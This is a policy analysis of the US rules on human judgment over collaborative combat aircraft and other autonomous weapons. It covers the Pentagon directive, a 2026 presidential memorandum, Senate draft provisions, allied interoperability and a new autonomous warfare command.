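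In the reverse case, if an Australian Wedgetail operator gave an American Fury permission to fire, the US Air Force could still keep its July promise, because it promised a human operator without specifying nationality. But the directive calls for operators to be trained and certified for the weapon. The United States would have to train the Australian operator itself or accept Australia's assurance that the operator had been trained.

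Shared software complicates both approvals. If Australia loaded an American company's mission autonomy software onto a Ghost Bat, the aircraft would behave differently from the one Australia's lawyers had reviewed. They would have to review it again, and they would need test results that the company or the Pentagon might not want to share. Making aircraft interchangeable creates this problem because each country can change the weapon faster than the other can review it.

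Finally, suppose the missile meant for C hits E, an airliner. Australia's policy requires an identifiable Australian official to be accountable, but it applies only to Australia's own defense organizations, not to the American who designated C. Each country could investigate its own people and conclude that the other side made the decisive mistake. The two governments could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand who gives final consent and keeping one shared record of what each person saw. Both countries have endorsed a 2023 declaration on responsible military use of AI, as the Australian Government noted in a 2025 submission to the UN, but the declaration's general principles do not specify who may fire.

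Europe will soon face the same questions. In September 2026, *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies* (Newdick, 2026) reported that allied interest in CCAs was growing and that US Air Forces in Europe was working to make a wide mix of future aircraft interoperable. It is unclear whether that work covers authority to fire. Engineers can make a German aircraft accept an American pilot's order to attack even if no one has decided whether the pilot may give it.

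## How binding are the rules, and who can change them?

Suppose the Air Force wanted its Furies to attack any enemy fighter inside a set area, without a pilot approving each attack. It could withdraw its July promise with a press release, and commanders could issue new rules of engagement in secret. Three senior officials would have to approve the weapon, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waived their review or the Pentagon rewrote the directive first. The Air Force would not need a vote in Congress, because no current statute appears to require a person to choose the targets of a conventional weapon. The people using the Furies would still have to follow the law of war, which no American official can waive.

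### From treaties to press releases

The table starts with the rules that are hardest to change.

| Source | Who can change it | Must the change be public? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | States together, through treaties or long practice | Treaties, yes |
| Statute | Congress and the President, or two thirds of each chamber over a veto | Yes |
| Presidential memorandum | The President | No |
| Department directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | No, but the defense committees in Congress must hear of it |
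| Rules of engagement | The President, the Secretary and authorized commanders | No, and they are usually secret |
| Official's remark | The official, or a successor | No |

A lower rule can be stricter than a higher one, but it cannot permit what a higher one forbids. A commander's rules of engagement could therefore require the pilot to approve every shot, even though the directive does not. Rules of engagement are orders, so a pilot who ignored them could face a court-martial. But a later commander with the necessary authority could quickly drop the requirement, possibly without the public ever knowing.

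If Congress passed a statute that contradicted an earlier law-of-war treaty, American courts would apply the statute, but the United States would still be breaking the treaty.

The directive applies throughout the Pentagon, whose leaders can rewrite it without inviting public comments or winning a vote in Congress. Ash Carter issued the first version in 2012 as Deputy Secretary of Defense, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The defense act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so they may learn of a change only after it takes effect. The current text is also valid only for a limited period, as Human Rights Watch noted.

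Ordinary Pentagon guidance is even less binding. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for the responsible use of AI, including real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials working on 10 weapons and tools that use AI. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, said the memo is "not a department instruction". The survey was small and some projects were at an early stage, but it shows that programs can easily depart from guidance they are not required to follow.

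The July promise that CCAs will not fire autonomously has even less force than that memo, because it appeared only in an announcement about a test. The Air Force could strengthen the promise by writing it into orders or building a lock into the software.

### The memorandum of June 2026

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. Section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Secretary of Defense (there called the Secretary of War) 90 days to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year to account for AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities".

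The update must ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and chooses systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective. Everyone in that chain is a person, but the definition does not specify which decisions a person must make. A general could authorize an attack on enemy fighters, and a pilot could pass that authority on to Furies by drawing a box on a map. If the Furies then chose fighters A, B and C by themselves, they would arguably still respect the chain of command, because they would be carrying out its orders.

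The memorandum never mentions human judgment. It criticizes America's competitors for using AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", but does not define that phrase or expressly require such oversight of American weapons.

Another of its requirements might restrict CCAs more. All AI that national security agencies adopt must be designed to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor the system and take corrective action as needed. The 2023 directive does not require anyone to watch an autonomous weapon during an attack. A strict reading of "controllable" could therefore rule out a Fury that keeps choosing targets after it loses contact with its pilot. The words "as needed" also allow a looser reading, in which engineers correct the software after the flight.

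The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Anduril, for example, could not send new targeting software to a Fury without the government's approval. In early 2026 the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, over contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, but that dispute did not change the directive.

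Reviewing the directive every year makes sense because the technology changes quickly. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a new policy could be outdated within six months. But a CCA takes years to develop, so the rules could change several times between the first senior review and the second. The memorandum does not specify whether an approval under an old version would still count under a new one.

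### No new text by December

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. News and web searches on 4 December 2026 found no new version of the directive, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force. Anyone who relies on it can check the Pentagon's directives website, where a replacement would normally appear.

The Pentagon more likely missed the deadline than issued an update without publishing it, because it published both earlier versions of the directive, and companies and allies need to know what the directive requires. Still, it may have kept an update unpublished. It approved its new targeting doctrine in April without telling the public, and NDTV reports that the only publicly available edition dates from 2018. Nobody can go to court to enforce the deadline, because the memorandum expressly creates no enforceable rights.

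Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) guesses that the rewrite may relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk uses and retain "human-in-the-loop requirements" for lethal weapons. But the 2023 text already exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment from the senior review, and it contains no general human-in-the-loop requirement to retain.

A Pentagon official made a similar mistake in June by telling NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. If the Pentagon wrote that claim into the new version, it would tighten the rules considerably. A pilot might then have to approve every shot, or at least select every target, depending on the definition of "in the loop".

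The directive's definitions may matter more than its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment." At present, a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a type of aircraft does not. If the Pentagon changed the definition to include types, a Fury that hunted one model of fighter across a wide area could be classed as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review, even if the human judgment requirement stayed the same.

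CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* instead recommends broadening the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force. Suppose software on an F-22 labels E hostile and assigns a Fury to attack it. Under the proposal, officials would review the F-22's software as part of the weapon. This would close a gap, but the review could become very large if it covered every radar and database that feeds the software.

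### Friendly fire and foreign bases

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that an update that significantly weakened the safeguards and reviews would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians in host countries (Gallego, 2026). He asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. About a week after the letter, NOTUS reported that he had not received a reply.

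Gallego's most original concern was that the United States could lose access to allied bases and airspace, which it needs other governments' permission to use. If an autonomous weapon killed an ally's soldiers or civilians, that ally might withdraw its permission. An enemy could therefore have a reason to cause such deaths by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

An enemy might try to make an allied transport plane look like a fighter to a CCA. If a Fury CCA shot the plane down, the ally might withdraw permission to use an airfield, closing it without the enemy firing a missile. The risk is especially high for CCAs because the Air Force wants to base some of them at different airfields from the crewed jets, and so may need permission to use more airfields.

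Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the possibility of such a plot, but he did not claim to know of one. The United States has lost access after a deadly mistake before. In November 2011, American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers near the Afghan border. Pakistan closed NATO's supply routes for about seven months and ordered the Americans to leave Shamsi air base. The case supports Gallego's point about the consequences of a mistake, but because people made the decisions in that attack, it doesn't show that autonomous weapons would cause more mistakes.

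He also asked whether, and how often, the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. That question would apply to a Fury that crossed an ally's airspace on its way to combat. An ally that knew the rules for the aircraft's weapons could decide beforehand whether to allow the flight, rather than learning the rules after an accident.

The administration argues that delay is also dangerous. According to the memorandum, earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, while competitors kept deploying autonomous technology. The memorandum argues that AI can protect American forces and make attacks more precise, which would reduce harm to civilians. Its policy is therefore to speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the aim is to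 give the military advanced, secure and reliable AI while ensuring responsible use.

The argument is partly convincing, because software that checks E against civilian flight plans could save lives, and a slow purchasing process would leave pilots without it. But the argument does not show that the senior review is one of the unnecessary barriers. No public record shows a CCA undergoing that review, so there is no public evidence that it has delayed one. The Pentagon can also already waive the review for urgent military needs.

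Fast targeting can also repeat old mistakes. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck a girls' school that it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) quotes the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who argued that people had failed to update a database and others had built a system "fast enough to make that failure lethal". The published accounts do not describe a weapon that chose the school by itself, so they support Gallego's concern about haste more than a concern about autonomy.

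Michael Horowitz, who ran the previous update, was less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, and that the current text was meant to adapt to new technology. But he thought Congress could usefully pass a law that put people at the center of decisions to use force. His trust is reasonable where a fault would endanger the military's own missions. It is less reassuring for E, because users might consider a Fury reliable if it shot down every enemy fighter, even if it occasionally shot down an airliner too.

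### The Senate committee's rules

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the defense act for fiscal 2027. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft repeats the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment and tries to give it more content. The weapons it covers would have to:

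- allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind their selection of targets.

The committee's draft would write the existing senior review of autonomous weapons into law, so a Secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting the directive. The committee was not trying to stop these weapons, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

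The rule on supervision could matter most for a CCA. An area-and-time mode would probably satisfy it while the pilot had a working link. A Fury that continued to choose targets after jamming cut the link would be much harder to justify, because nobody could supervise it or stop an attack. The Pentagon might argue that the weapon was designed to allow supervision and that the enemy interrupted it. Whether that argument worked would depend on the final wording.

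"Manual control" would also need a definition, because a CCA has no cockpit and its operators give orders instead of steering with a stick. Major Search's order to fly to a planned heading, after the software had turned the wrong way, might count as manual control.

Records would help investigators most after a mistake. If a Fury attacked E, they could see which sensor readings the software had used and what label it had assigned. Recording the logic is harder when the software learned from examples, because engineers may be able to save every input and output but not explain why one led to the other.

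The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the software labeled an airliner hostile and the pilot refused the shot, nobody would be hurt, but a record of the refusal would help show how often the software makes this mistake and how often pilots catch it.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. It is uncertain whether the office has to examine CCAs now, but it would have to if the rules covered them. However, the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, so it might not have enough staff to do this.

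The published summaries don't make clear whether all these rules would apply to a CCA that attacks only targets a pilot has selected. If they applied only to weapons that can select their own targets, the Air Force could avoid them for its first CCAs by classifying those aircraft as semi-autonomous.

### Senator Kelly's amendment

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, added a measure that would require "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer say the measure would write the 2023 directive into law and effectively override Trump's order to update it. The Arms Control Association says the committee's rules largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and include substantial parts of another by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

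If Kelly's measure became law, it would override a new directive wherever the two conflicted. The Pentagon could still rewrite the rest of the directive, and officials would still have to interpret "appropriate".

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer also write that the amendment would block the removal of people from the "kill chain", the sequence of steps in an attack. That claim is too strong if the amendment only gives the 2023 policy the force of law, because the policy allows weapons that select their own targets. A commander could take ultimate responsibility for a Fury's attack on a target without knowing that the target existed. For a CCA, the amendment would protect the existing safeguards from being rewritten, but it would not turn the Air Force's July promise into law.

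A President might object that Congress cannot tell a commander in chief how to fight. Congress could reply that the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces. Courts rarely settle such disputes, so Congress is in a stronger position when it controls what the Pentagon may buy. A law that funded Furies only if they had a lock to prevent autonomous firing would be harder for a President to ignore than a law about how pilots should use them.

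### Two bills and a short calendar

The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. It is unclear whether the bill contains similar rules on human judgment. If it doesn't, House negotiators could ask the Senate to drop its rules. If the Senate agreed, CCAs would remain under the directive and the existing laws on reports to Congress.

The committee's version, S. 4784, never reached a vote in the full Senate. A motion to begin debate failed 50–46 on 14 July because it needed 60 votes. By mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). At the start of December, the negotiations were in their final stage, and party leaders were reportedly considering combining the defense bill with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military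 Integration From NDAA*. Congress had not yet enacted any of the proposed rules.

Both bills will lapse if they are not enacted before a new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Reed, who played a leading part in writing the Senate's rules, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. If the bills lapse, he will probably be in charge of writing the committee's next version. He would still need the House's agreement, and either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

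The new majority could also learn more without passing a law. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants more public testimony from senior Pentagon officials. A committee could ask the Air Force whether it has exempted the Fury from the senior review. The Air Force might answer only in a closed session, but members would still learn whether anyone had reviewed the weapon.

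### A new command for autonomous weapons

Some authority over CCAs could also move to a new organization, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A four-star officer will lead the command, which is meant to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for all the services (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

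Hegseth said the new autonomous warfare command would have powers similar to those of a military service, Voice of America reported in *Глава Пентагону оголосив про створення командування автономної війни, враховуючи досвід України*. That would be unusual, because a service such as the Air Force normally buys aircraft and trains crews, while a combatant command uses them in operations. Special Operations Command already does some of both. It can buy equipment that only special forces need, but it often starts with aircraft that another service has bought. The new command could do the same with CCAs, letting the Air Force buy the jets and adding its own software or training.

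There is no public evidence so far that the Autonomous Warfare Command has authority over CCAs. The Air Force awarded the production contracts in June, and its own units have run the missile tests and exercises. The command is still being set up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that leaders of a Pentagon effort called Project Agincourt issued a memo with near-term deadlines for the command two months after Hegseth's speech.

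Voice of America reports that the Pentagon announced an office on 1 July to coordinate its drone programs, including the development and purchase of autonomous systems. That description could cover CCAs, but there is no public confirmation that this office, or any portfolio manager for unmanned systems, controls the CCA program.

The Senate committee's draft would create a similar command by law and give it responsibility for joint training, doctrine and operational use, among other things. If those duties extended to CCAs, the command could write the procedures that determine whether a pilot normally approves each shot or only names a target, though it could not lawfully skip the senior review. Its commander would then be responsible both for expanding the use of autonomous weapons and for making sure that nobody used exempt CCAs outside the limits of their exemption.
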